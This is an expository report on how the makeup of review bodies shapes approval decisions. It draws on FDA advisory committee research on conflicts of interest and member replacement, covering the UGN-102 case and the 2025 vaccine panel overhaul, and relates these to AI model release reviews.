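# How the makeup of review bodies affects decisions to release AI systems

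## How a review body turns evidence into a decision

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, a review body usually has to agree to it. A review body is a group of people who examine a product, study, launch or model, then approve it, refuse it or advise whoever makes the decision. Two groups with the same evidence sometimes reach opposite verdicts, so who sits on the body can change the outcome. Most of what researchers know about this comes from medicine and spaceflight, where review bodies have worked for decades and left records.

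The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines, can consult an advisory committee about a drug. The committee is made up mostly of outside experts. Its members question the company and FDA staff, normally in public, then vote and give their reasons.

A research ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, reviews proposed studies on human beings. Its members include scientists and lay people, and researchers who need its approval may not start without it.

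At a launch readiness review, engineers and managers meet shortly before a spaceflight and report whether the parts they are responsible for are ready. A senior manager then decides whether to go ahead.

An AI release review does a similar job for a new model, especially a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The reviewers, many of whom work for the developer, look at the model's safeguards and at tests of what it can do. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

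### One application from start to finish

In August 2024, the drug company UroGen Pharma applied to the FDA for approval to sell UGN-102, a gel that carries the chemotherapy drug mitomycin (Ryan, 2025, *FDA's ODAC Votes Against Risk/Benefit Profile of UGN-102*). A clinician puts the gel into the bladder through a catheter once a week for six weeks. The treatment is for adults whose low-grade bladder tumours have come back after surgery and who would otherwise face the same surgery again.

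An application like this goes first to a review division of FDA staff, who check the company's data and form their own view. The division's director usually decides whether to consult an advisory committee, according to FDA's public guide to the committees. A committee usually has nine standing members, including the chair, and FDA can add temporary members who know the disease in question. Under FDA guidance, the company prepares briefing papers for the members to read before the meeting.

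On May 21, 2025, the agency's cancer-drug committee reviewed UroGen's gel. *FDA ODAC Votes 5 to 4 Against UGN-102 for Recurrent LG-IR-NMIBC* (Sava, 2025) records the arguments. UroGen relied mainly on ENVISION, a trial with no comparison group in which all 240 patients were to get the gel. After three months, 173 patients had no detectable tumour, about 78% of those doctors could assess. Doctors confirmed that 137 of the 173 were still clear a year later. UroGen had also begun a randomised trial of the gel against surgery, but ended it before enrolling enough patients to settle the comparison.

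FDA's staff accepted that the gel clears tumours, since tumours of this type do not normally vanish by themselves. They were much less sure how long the benefit lasts. The disease returns at very different speeds in different people, so without a comparison group nobody could tell how much of the tumour-free year was due to the drug and how much to the disease being slow to return. Side effects also lasted for weeks, and no trial had properly compared them with those of surgery.

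The members voted on one question, whether the overall balance of benefit and risk was favourable. Four said yes and five said no. Two doctors who voted differently saw much the same gap in the evidence. Neil Vasan of Columbia University, who voted no, found the benefit "very hard to ascertain" and regretted the lack of a randomised trial. Mark Ball of the National Cancer Institute, who voted yes, also thought a randomised trial preferable, but pointed to precedent for trials without a comparison group in this disease.

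Their vote was advisory, and on June 12, three weeks later, FDA (2025) approved the drug based on the ENVISION trial. UroGen agreed to complete the trial and report every year on the patients who remained tumour-free, according to BioSpace's *UroGen's Bladder Cancer Drug Wins FDA Approval Over Adcomm's Objections*.

### The two errors and required confidence

A review body can release something it should have held back (a false approval) or hold back something it should have released (a false rejection). False approvals tend to come to light. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx, for instance, withdrew it after studies linked it to heart attacks. False rejections are harder to spot, because the patients who would have done better on a rejected drug never take it.

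A member who is unsure has to choose which error to risk. Call p the probability, in that member's judgment, that the product is safe (for a drug, safe and effective). Let L1 be the loss the member attaches to a false approval and L2 the loss from a false rejection, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. Approving goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. Refusing goes wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L2. The member should approve when the first is no larger than the second:

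(1 − p) × L1 ≤ p × L2

Adding p × L1 to both sides and dividing by L1 + L2 gives

p ≥ L1 / (L1 + L2)

The fraction on the right is the member's required confidence, the lowest probability of safety at which he or she would vote to approve.

Suppose two members read the same file and agree that the product is 80% likely to be safe. One weighs the two errors equally (L1 = L2), which sets the bar for approval at 50%, and votes yes. The other considers a false approval nine times as bad as a false rejection, which sets the bar at 90%. For this member, approving has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so this member votes no. The votes differ because the members weigh the errors differently, so further discussion of the evidence will not bring them to agree if both stay at 80%.

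The same rule is easier to apply using odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety, and the stricter member needs 9 to 1. New evidence would persuade that member if it were at least 2.25 times as likely to turn up for a safe product as for an unsafe one. Economists often take logarithms of the odds so that they can add the effects of separate pieces of evidence. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, the economists Canen and Iaryczower (2024) model the FDA's committees with each member approving once the log-odds of safety pass a personal threshold.

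In practice, members do not write down L1 and L2, and products are rarely just safe or unsafe. A body can often attach conditions, as FDA did with UroGen, or put off the vote to learn more. In Canen and Iaryczower's model, the committee keeps asking questions until the shared evidence is strong enough in one direction, then votes. An organisation can also raise or lower every member's bar through its burden of proof, the rule on whether safety or danger must be shown. The number of yes votes needed for approval determines which member's bar decides the outcome. Under a simple majority, it is the member whose bar is in the middle.

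### Three routes from membership to the verdict

The formula separates three ways that a change of members could change the outcome. New members may know different things, and so estimate a different probability that the product is safe. They may weigh the two errors differently. They may also gain or lose something personally, regardless of how the product affects anyone else.

People who ask for more experts on a review body usually expect the experts' knowledge to improve its decisions. Administrative constraints can keep a body from getting that knowledge. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports, citing an agency insider, that a hiring freeze kept FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the specific diseases on the agenda for the May 2025 session that considered UGN-102.

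A personal stake changes how confident a member must be that a product is safe before approving it. Suppose the stricter member above also holds shares in the company and gains g from any approval, whether or not the product is safe. Refusing now means giving up g, so the required confidence drops to (L1 − g) / (L1 + L2). With L1 = 9, L2 = 1 and g = 2, it falls from 90% to 70%. If the member is 80% confident, they now vote yes, perhaps without noticing that anything has changed. Fear of blame for a disaster raises the required confidence, because it adds to the loss from a false approval.

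Some evidence on the other two routes comes from what members say after they vote. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read 990 such explanations from the cancer-drug committee, covering 2008 to 2022. In 92 (9.3%), the member described the choice as hard. Members mentioned patients' unmet need, which is a reason to fear a false rejection, in 15 of the 35 hard votes for approval but only 8 of the 46 against. Those who voted against more often doubted the evidence itself. They cited an unconvincing after-the-fact analysis in 19 of the 46 votes, compared with 7 of the 35 for approval. These numbers are small, and members were explaining their votes in public, where they are unlikely to give a personal stake as a reason.

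Members reported difficulty more often when the FDA asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than when it asked whether to approve the drug. One member thought the FDA should approve a drug but struggled because the question was about benefits and risks.

A vote alone does not show how likely a member thought safety was, or how likely it had to be for that member to vote yes. A member who votes no may think safety is 70% likely and require 75%, or think it is 85% likely and require 90%. Canen and Iaryczower tried to separate members' beliefs from their thresholds, using transcripts of committee meetings from 2007 to 2020. They converted the presenters' words into a running measure of how favourable the evidence was, then inferred each member's threshold from that member's vote.

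Seven of the fifteen committees had an estimated chance of a correct recommendation above 80%, and four had one below 50%. Those four did poorly almost entirely because of how their members weighed false approvals against false rejections, rather than because they had worse information. Each was very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and bad at the other. A committee that dreads false approvals will reject many good products on purpose, so this pattern need not reflect incompetence. Information still mattered a good deal, though, and cutting discussion time generally made recommendations much less accurate.

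They found that, on any one case, members of the same committee had fairly similar thresholds for approval, and that most of the variation came from differences between cases. This is evidence against the picture of a panel split between cautious and bold members. Perhaps specialists in the same field learn to fear the same mistakes. All of these findings depend on a model, however. The researchers inferred whether a product deserved approval from what people said about it in the meeting, and did not check how it later fared with patients.

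### Advice and the power to decide

An advisory body makes recommendations to whoever decides, while a binding body makes the decision itself. FDA's committees are advisory by law. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, gives the head of the agency "sole discretion" over any matter a committee considers. A neighbouring rule in the federal code, published by eCFR, excludes groups with mainly operational responsibility from the definition of an advisory committee, and gives FDA's own committee on research with human subjects as an example. In US research under the federal rules, a research ethics board's refusal is binding, but an institution's managers can still stop a study that the board has approved. AI developers have set up both advisory and binding bodies.

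If the decider nearly always follows the advice, the difference between advising and deciding is mostly formal. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied how often FDA followed its committees across 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, of which 271 concerned the first approval of a product, by the count in RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*. FDA departed from the recommendation in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those departures it was more restrictive than a committee that had voted in favour, and in the rest it was less restrictive than a committee that had voted against. Departures were more common when the committee was divided. The 78% agreement rate was lower than the "more than 90%" that Zhang told BioWorld (*FDA to advisory committees*) people usually quoted.

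A later count seems to contradict this on direction. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, and found that FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. But here most of the departures on new drugs were approvals after a negative vote. The explanation is largely how long each team waited before looking. Zhang and colleagues stopped the clock after one year. Daval and colleagues looked at both points, and their figures for first approvals turn round in between:

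| First approvals, 2010 to 2021 (Daval and colleagues) | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA had not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Departures in which FDA was stricter than the committee | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

One year after the vote, FDA was stricter than its committee in 22 of the 30 cases where they disagreed (73%), almost the same share that Zhang and colleagues found. Companies later resubmitted refused drugs, perhaps often with new evidence, and FDA approved many of them, usually without consulting the committee again. When FDA approved a drug after a no vote, the approval typically came 700 days later. So in the short run FDA has been somewhat harder to persuade than its advisers, and many of the later approvals did not overrule the committee. The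 approval of UGN-102 clearly did, because it came three weeks after the vote and relied on the same trial.

High agreement can also have causes other than influence. The members may persuade the agency, but they may also predict what it was going to do anyway, or FDA may assemble a committee that favours the answer it wants. Daval and colleagues raise all three possibilities but can't distinguish between them from their counts. FDA also chooses most of the cases that go to a committee. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and earlier research they cite found that the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

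FDA has recently gone against its committees more often, though the sample is small. BioSpace reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies' count, the agency did so in 3 of 7 votes in 2025, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. In two of those three cases, including UGN-102, it granted approval after a negative vote. In September 2025, KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that agency leaders wanted to stop sending individual drugs to committees.

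FDA committee votes have not stopped entirely. In June 2026 a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). The agency approved the vaccine on August 5 (ABC News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine*, 2026). On September 30 it began a nationwide search for new voting members and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026).

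## Members with financial ties to the applicant

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could sway a member's judgment. Researchers can study how such stakes affect votes on the FDA's drug committees because members have to declare them and the votes are public. Most studies have found a small effect or none. The clearest exception is members with ties only to the applicant, the company seeking approval.

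### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about their links to the products and companies on the agenda. They list investments, jobs, patents, research grants and recent paid consulting, speaking or writing. They also list what a spouse or dependent child owns.

FDA staff check the forms for two kinds of problem. A member has a financial conflict if the meeting could affect the finances of the member or close family. A member has an appearance issue if some other relationship, such as closeness to someone involved in the meeting, would make a reasonable observer doubt the member's impartiality. FDA can then recuse the member from the meeting or let the member take part anyway.

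FDA lets someone with a financial conflict take part by granting a waiver. It can do this if the stake is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. Some waivers allow the member to join the discussion but not to vote. FDA must publish the type and size of the stake, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. If the concern is only that a member might appear biased, FDA grants an authorisation instead and does not publish the details.

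*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 17 meetings of the committees that review opioid painkillers, held between June 2018 and May 2025. FDA sent 496 invitations. Conflict-of-interest checks led to 15 recusals, seven authorisations and one waiver, for a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competitors of the applicant. Outsiders can't easily tell which financial ties FDA allows, because the agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

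### Why experts tend to have ties

The FDA and drug companies want the same specialists. Companies hire experts in a disease to run trials, monitor their safety, advise and give talks, and often fund research at the experts' universities. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), a Searle Civil Justice Institute report by the finance professor Joseph Golec and the legal scholar James Cooper, cites a survey of academic medical researchers. About 60% felt that industry involvement had contributed to their most important scientific work, and those with industry relationships published more top research articles.

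Camara and Kyle found in *Experts and Financial Ties* that committee members with industry ties likewise publish more and win more grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

When members of a drug review committee have financial ties to the applicant, their votes are hard to interpret. They may vote differently because of the money or because they know more about the disease. Companies may also hire people who already think well of their drugs and would have voted yes without being paid.

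### Taking conflicted members out of the count

Peter Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, led the study that later researchers built on. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) examined the records of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, most often consulting work or shares. Only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal.

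At 76 of the meetings, members voted yes or no on a particular drug. The share of members with financial ties had no detectable relation to the outcome. The researchers then recounted the votes without the members who had ties. Of the 43 meetings where this was possible, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 and more favourable at 8. The winning side did not change at any of them.

The drop in the margin when members with ties are excluded is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of the votes were unanimously in favour. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, excluding them cuts the margin from 12 to 9, whatever their motives were.

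Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, who worked for a consultancy under contract to FDA, Eastern Research Group, extended Lurie's data in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (2009). They added meetings up to early 2008 and committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines, for a total of 172 votes. When they left out unanimous votes and removed only members with ties to the applicant, the voting margin became less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18, which is about what chance would produce.

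Excluding the votes of every member with any financial tie would have changed 7 of 139 results. Six of those changes would have created or broken an even split. The seventh would have reversed a 9 to 6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of the flu vaccine FluMist exceeded its risks for certain young children.

Both teams also compared how members with and without ties voted at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. In the table, 1 means the two groups were equally likely to vote for the product, and a higher number means members with ties were more likely to. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

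| Whom the member had a tie to | Lurie and colleagues, 2001 to 2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) |

Members with ties to a competitor seem to have been more favourable to the applicant's product, if anything. They cast 95 yes votes. In a separate simulation, Ackerley and colleagues estimated that they would have cast 82.5, with an upper limit of 92.9, if they had voted like the other members.

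FDA took this pattern as evidence that financial ties do not bias votes, since a competitor's consultant who votes yes is apparently voting against the client's interest. Lurie's team suggested that a tie to any drug company might accompany a favorable attitude toward the whole industry. They also pointed out that their figure for ties to the applicant came from only 11 meetings. An approval may not hurt a competitor, because a company with a similar drug in development may benefit when FDA accepts the evidence for the first drug.

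Members with conflicts of interest can still decide an individual case. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting, not included in their study, on three painkillers from the same class as Vioxx. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members with conflicts had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

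### Members with ties only to the applicant

A specialist who advises six drug companies is in a different position from one who advises only the applicant. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) distinguishes between the two. It uses a regression to estimate how much a tie matters after adjusting for other differences, based on 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

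Members with ties only to the applicant had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the applicant but not for its competitors had 4.97 times the odds.

According to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, The Milbank Quarterly's summary of a study it published, committee members who owned shares only in the applicant or gave paid talks only for it had higher odds of voting in its favour. Members who took honoraria from both the applicant and its competitors had lower odds than members with no financial ties.

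An odds ratio is easier to picture as a change in probability. Suppose a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting yes. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.49 gives odds of 2.235, which is a probability of 2.235 / 3.235, or about 69%. The same calculation with the odds ratio for members of the applicant's advisory board gives 88%.

On a committee of nine that decides by simple majority, one member with an exclusive tie decides the result only if the other eight split 4 to 4. In that case, the tie raises the chance of a favourable result from 60% to 69%. If each of the other eight has a 60% chance of voting yes, independently of the rest, they split evenly about 23% of the time. The tie therefore raises the overall chance of a favourable result by 0.23 × 9 percentage points, from 73.3% to 75.4%, or about one extra favourable result for every 50 decisions.

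The effect grows with the number of members who have ties to the applicant and with the strength of those ties. Three members with exclusive ties would raise the committee's chance of a favourable vote from 73% to 79%, and a single member who sits on the applicant's advisory board would raise it to 80%. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because members hear the same evidence and often all vote the same way.

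This helps explain why removing conflicted members changed so few results. Only 22 of the meetings in Lurie's test had a member with a tie to the applicant. If the bias that Pham-Kanter found changed one result in 50, the researchers would have expected to see no changes in those 22 meetings.

Her results have weaknesses. Members voted on about three questions per meeting, so the 15,739 votes amount to far fewer independent observations. Advisory board posts are missing from the journal's list of the most common ties, so the figure of 4.97 probably comes from a small number of people. A company also presumably picks advisers who already believe in its drug, so the tie itself may not explain their votes.

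An employee or shareholder of an AI company who reviews its models has an exclusive tie, probably stronger than any the FDA would allow, because much of that person's income or savings may depend on the company. This is an inference from studies of drug committees, which did not examine reviewers of AI models.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define ties differently. In Golec and Cooper's 2013 data, 89.1% of conflicts from 2002 to 2012 involved a competitor and 24.5% involved the applicant. These add up to 113.6%, so at least 13.6% involved both. Therefore, more than half of the conflicts that a researcher would label as ties to the applicant also involved a competitor, and Pham-Kanter found no clear bias for such spread ties.

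Combining the two groups hides much of the effect she found. At a baseline yes rate of 60%, her estimates imply that members with exclusive ties are 1.15 times as likely to vote yes as members without ties, and members with spread ties are 1.06 times as likely. The average for the two groups in these proportions is about 1.10. That is at the top of the range that Ackerley and colleagues found for ties to the applicant, so the two studies are in some tension but do not contradict each other outright.

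The definition of a conflict can change the direction of the result. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, first used FDA's own narrow measure and found a consistent but weak tendency for conflicted members to vote for approval. With a broader measure, they found a significant tendency to vote against, possibly because it includes more leading researchers, who may be harder to impress. Camara and Kyle also looked beyond FDA's records, to the ties that members disclose in their scientific papers, but found that members with ties were more likely to vote yes.

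All of these studies also leave out the people FDA excluded for conflicts. Lurie, who later worked at FDA, made this point about his own field in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024). In his experience, FDA recuses more members for conflicts than it grants waivers to, and the recused members may well have had the more serious conflicts. He compared studying only the members with waivers to judging a sieve "by the items that slipped through." The studies therefore cover the conflicts that remain after screening and provide little evidence about what would happen if FDA stopped screening.

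The stakes that remain are often modest. In Ackerley's data, 83% of consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found weak or statistically insignificant movements in the share prices of the companies that a meeting was supposed to affect. If a share price moves by 1%, a member who owns $25,000 of the stock gains or loses $250. A personal gain of that size should hardly move the threshold in the formula for required confidence. However, an average can hide large price movements around a few surprising votes, and share prices don't measure loyalty or the hope of future work.

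One might expect appearance issues to matter even less. While at FDA, Lurie and his colleagues compared these issues with votes at meetings from 2008 to 2014. They found no association and published the results in 2017. Lurie called the finding reassuring but said that the study "was not highly powered," meaning that it could have missed a real effect. GAO cites a count of 201 authorisations for members with appearance issues to take part, across 385 meetings over those years, or about one for every two meetings.

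The results can also depend on which votes are compared. Golec and Cooper's 2013 report pooled 5,719 votes from 316 meetings. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without them 62.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But pooling combines votes on strong and weak drugs, so a real bias could disappear in the average if conflicted experts sat more often on committees with weaker applications. Comparing members at the same meeting, as Lurie's team did, avoids this problem but leaves far fewer cases, because it excludes every unanimous vote and every meeting without conflicts.

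None of these comparisons shows whether the conflicted members were wrong. Cooper and Golec later tried to test this by comparing committee votes with the FDA's eventual decisions. If conflicts led committees to endorse bad drugs, the FDA should have approved fewer drugs than the conflicted committees endorsed. According to figures published by RAPS, committees with a conflict in the drug's favour endorsed 80% of drugs, and the FDA approved 90%. For committees without conflicts, the figures were 69.1% and 71.1%. This is mildly reassuring, but the FDA already knew how the committees had voted, so its approvals are not an independent check.

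Camara and Kyle built a statistical model of voting that estimates each member's skill separately from any bias associated with a financial tie. Members with ties tended to be more skilled and more likely to vote yes. When they removed the ties in the model, the chance that a member would vote for a given drug changed only slightly. If they are right, a member with ties may judge the evidence better than a colleague without them, but also need slightly less of it to approve. Like Canen and Iaryczower's result, this one depends on the model.

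When companies choose who speaks, testimony can strongly favour them even if nobody changes their mind for money. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence linking financial conflicts to committee members' votes. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Drug companies pay for some speakers to travel to the meetings and have little reason to pay for critics to attend.

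### Excluding members with ties

After his 2006 study came out, Lurie argued that the FDA should tighten its rules, even though removing the conflicted members would not have changed any result. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that nobody would accept such conflicts in a jury. The economist John Calfee, who sometimes consulted for industry, disagreed. He thought the same numbers showed that leading doctors put their reputations before their financial interests, and said that top scholars without conflicts are always hard to find.

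Sources disagree about how hard it is to find qualified committee members without financial ties. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says* reports that a review commissioned by FDA found conflict-free committees expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields. In 2008 GAO also found barriers to recruiting qualified people without conflicts, but thought FDA might have reduced them by searching more widely. Lurie's team noted that 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept the share of members with ties at or below 20%.

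In 2007, Congress passed a law that capped the number of waivers, and waivers became less common. Patient groups lobbied for a looser approach, and the head of the FDA's drug centre said that the agency was struggling to fill vacancies with experts in highly technical fields. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply after the 2007 law. Members also became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what people worried about industry influence would have expected. Perhaps the experts who left had been better at spotting weak evidence. But Cooper and Golec compared votes before and after one law, and the drugs that came to committees may have changed over the same period. More votes for approval are not necessarily bad, since some of them may have prevented false rejections. The loss of expertise is harder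 to defend, because members who understand the evidence less well are likely to wrongly approve more drugs and wrongly reject more drugs.

Rules on experts' conflicts can also fail to cover other members' ties. Each committee usually has a consumer representative, and some have a patient representative. In Golec and Cooper's 2013 data, patient representatives with conflicts voted for approval 85.7% of the time, against 68.2% for those without. For consumer representatives, the figures were 69.0% and 55.9%. Both gaps were much larger than the one for experts, but they involved few people and were not statistically significant by the usual test. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that FDA has paid less attention to representatives active in advocacy groups partly funded by drug companies.

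FDA could make its panels more independent and lose less expertise if it focused on members whose ties are only to the applicant. In the 2013 figures, at most 11% of conflicts involved the applicant and no competitor. FDA could turn away members with these conflicts, starting with anyone on the applicant's advisory board, and still keep most of the experts who have worked with industry. It would lose the most expertise in rare diseases, where a single company may fund much of the research and the people who know most may have worked only with that company.

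FDA can still hear from people with financial ties to the applicant without giving them a vote. It can grant them a limited waiver, or invite them as guest speakers who state their interests at the meeting. This would not remove their influence entirely, because a member without a conflict may be swayed by the person in the next seat, as Lurie told the Los Angeles Times. Neither Lurie's team nor Ackerley's found a statistically significant difference in how committees with more conflicted members voted, but their tests could have missed a small effect.

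## Who appoints the members, and what replacing them changes

Conflict-of-interest rules usually remove a few members from a review body, but whoever appoints the body can replace every member and pick people whose opinions are already well known. If the new members need much more or much less confidence than the old ones to approve a release, the appointer may have decided the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence.

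The effect of replacing members depends on how much the new members differ from the old ones. Canen and Iaryczower simulated replacements on FDA committees and found mostly small effects. But in June 2025, the US health secretary replaced every member of a vaccine committee, and within six months the new committee had reversed long-standing advice.

### How the committees learn and vote

In Canen and Iaryczower's model, members repeatedly choose whether to hear more from the company's and FDA's presenters or to stop and vote. Hearing more gives them better information, but members who favor the likely outcome risk losing it, because the next answer could change the majority. When enough members want to stop, or time runs out, they vote and a simple majority decides.

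The middle member still decides the verdict, but members with higher or lower bars for approval can decide how long the discussion lasts. In one of the paper's numerical examples, five of nine members need to be 50% confident to approve, the strictest needs to be 69% confident, and there is time for one more answer. If a simple majority can end the discussion, the committee stops once its shared belief falls to 28% or rises to 72%. If all nine have to agree to stop, the committee will not stop and approve until the belief reaches 84%, because the strictest member can make the others hear more evidence first.

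The researchers fitted this model to 10,390 votes on 803 questions from 361 meetings. For 14 of the 15 committees, the model matched the votes best if discussion ended only when everyone was ready. This is consistent with the FDA's guidance that chairs should let members air every concern before a vote.

To score the evidence, the researchers used software to learn which words members used to explain yes votes and which they used to explain no votes. They then looked for those words in each 300-word stretch of the presenters' remarks. This assumes that presenters and members mean the same thing by a word. Answers to questions were more informative than prepared presentations and less favourable to the product, probably because presenters had less control over the subject.

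### Why some committees did badly

The seven committees that did best in the model and the four that did worst tended to make different mistakes:

| Committee | Questions that won a majority | Chance of a correct recommendation | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 85% | Above 80% | False approval |
| Cancer drugs | 49% | Above 80% | False approval |
| Paediatric | 90% | Above 80% | False approval |
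| Gastrointestinal drugs | 64% | Above 80% | False rejection |
| Skin and eye drugs | 73% | Above 80% | Neither stands out |
| Reproductive and urologic drugs | 41% | Above 80% | Neither stands out |
| Antiviral drugs | 75% | Above 80% | Neither stands out |
| Antimicrobial drugs | 70% | Below 50% | False approval |
| Hormone and metabolic drugs | 71% | Below 50% | False approval |
| Several small committees combined | 58% | Below 50% | False approval |
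| Heart and kidney drugs | 55% | Below 50% | False rejection |

The other four committees, which cover psychiatric drugs, pharmacy compounding, blood products and vaccines, came in between.

A panel of specialists that approves nearly everything is right only about as often as the products it reviews deserve approval. If 30% of them do, the panel will be right about 30% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, however much its members know.

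Clearer evidence did not make such committees accurate. By the model's estimates, the antimicrobial committee heard the clearest evidence of the fifteen, and the device committee heard some of the least clear. Yet the device committee was among the four most accurate, and the antimicrobial committee was among the four least accurate.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because they depend on the share of products that deserved approval. For the antimicrobial committee, the model's estimate of that share is 16%, with a standard error of 38 percentage points. If that estimate is wrong, the ranking of committees could be quite different.

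The table also shows that a committee's approval rate doesn't reliably show how cautious its members are. The cancer-drug committee backed fewer than half of the proposals it considered, but its more common error was to approve products it should have rejected. The blood and vaccine committees backed 96% and 93%, although their members were among the most reluctant to approve, according to the model's estimates. Those committees may have seen stronger applications. The same problem affects comparisons of a committee's votes before and after a change of members, because the cases change too.

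### Simulated replacements

Canen and Iaryczower then used the model to simulate committees with different members. First, they filled each committee with government scientists from FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In another simulation, they used people from the ten top-ranked research institutions. Both changes often made recommendations slightly more accurate, but neither helped every committee.

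Changes to the discussion had clearer effects. Eliminating it cut the chance of a correct recommendation by more than ten percentage points in eight committees, even though members would still have had the studies to read beforehand. Letting a simple majority or two-thirds of members end the discussion had little effect, but usually made a correct recommendation slightly less likely.

The voting records help explain why new members changed so little. When voting on the same question, government scientists were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote yes than otherwise similar members who worked outside government and research institutions. For people from the top ten institutions, the gap was less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Differences this small rarely change the middle member's threshold for voting yes by much.

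Stricter members should improve the antimicrobial committee, which tends to approve too much, but make the heart and kidney committee worse, since it already rejects too many good products. A committee's leaning also varies from case to case, so a member who corrects its usual mistake may add to the error in a particular case. The researchers therefore recommend fitting any reform to the committee.

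Government scientists were more reluctant than other members to support a company's product, but this difference nearly disappeared when the question was about one of FDA's own proposals. An agency that fills a committee with government scientists may therefore get tougher scrutiny of companies' products but not of its own proposals.

The simulations drew replacements from people whom FDA had already chosen for their expertise, so they show what happens when an appointer picks members with different employers, but not when an appointer picks members for their opinions.

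Suppose nine members must be 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 90% confident that a product is safe before they approve it, and all agree that this one is 68% likely to be safe. Four vote yes and five vote no. If the appointer replaces the strictest member with someone who needs only 50%, the product passes 5 to 4. If the members had thought the product only 52% likely to be safe, just one would have voted yes, and the appointer would have had to replace four of the other eight to get it approved. An appointer who can replace all nine members can get almost any result.

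### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director can overrule it, and did in 2021 over COVID-19 boosters, as the advocacy group Defend Public Health's *Amicus Brief* (2026) notes. But the committee's advice has more force than advice from the FDA's drug committees, because insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient.

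On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the vaccine panel. He said the panel would "no longer function as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas," according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*. He announced the first new members two days later and added others in September 2025 and January 2026.

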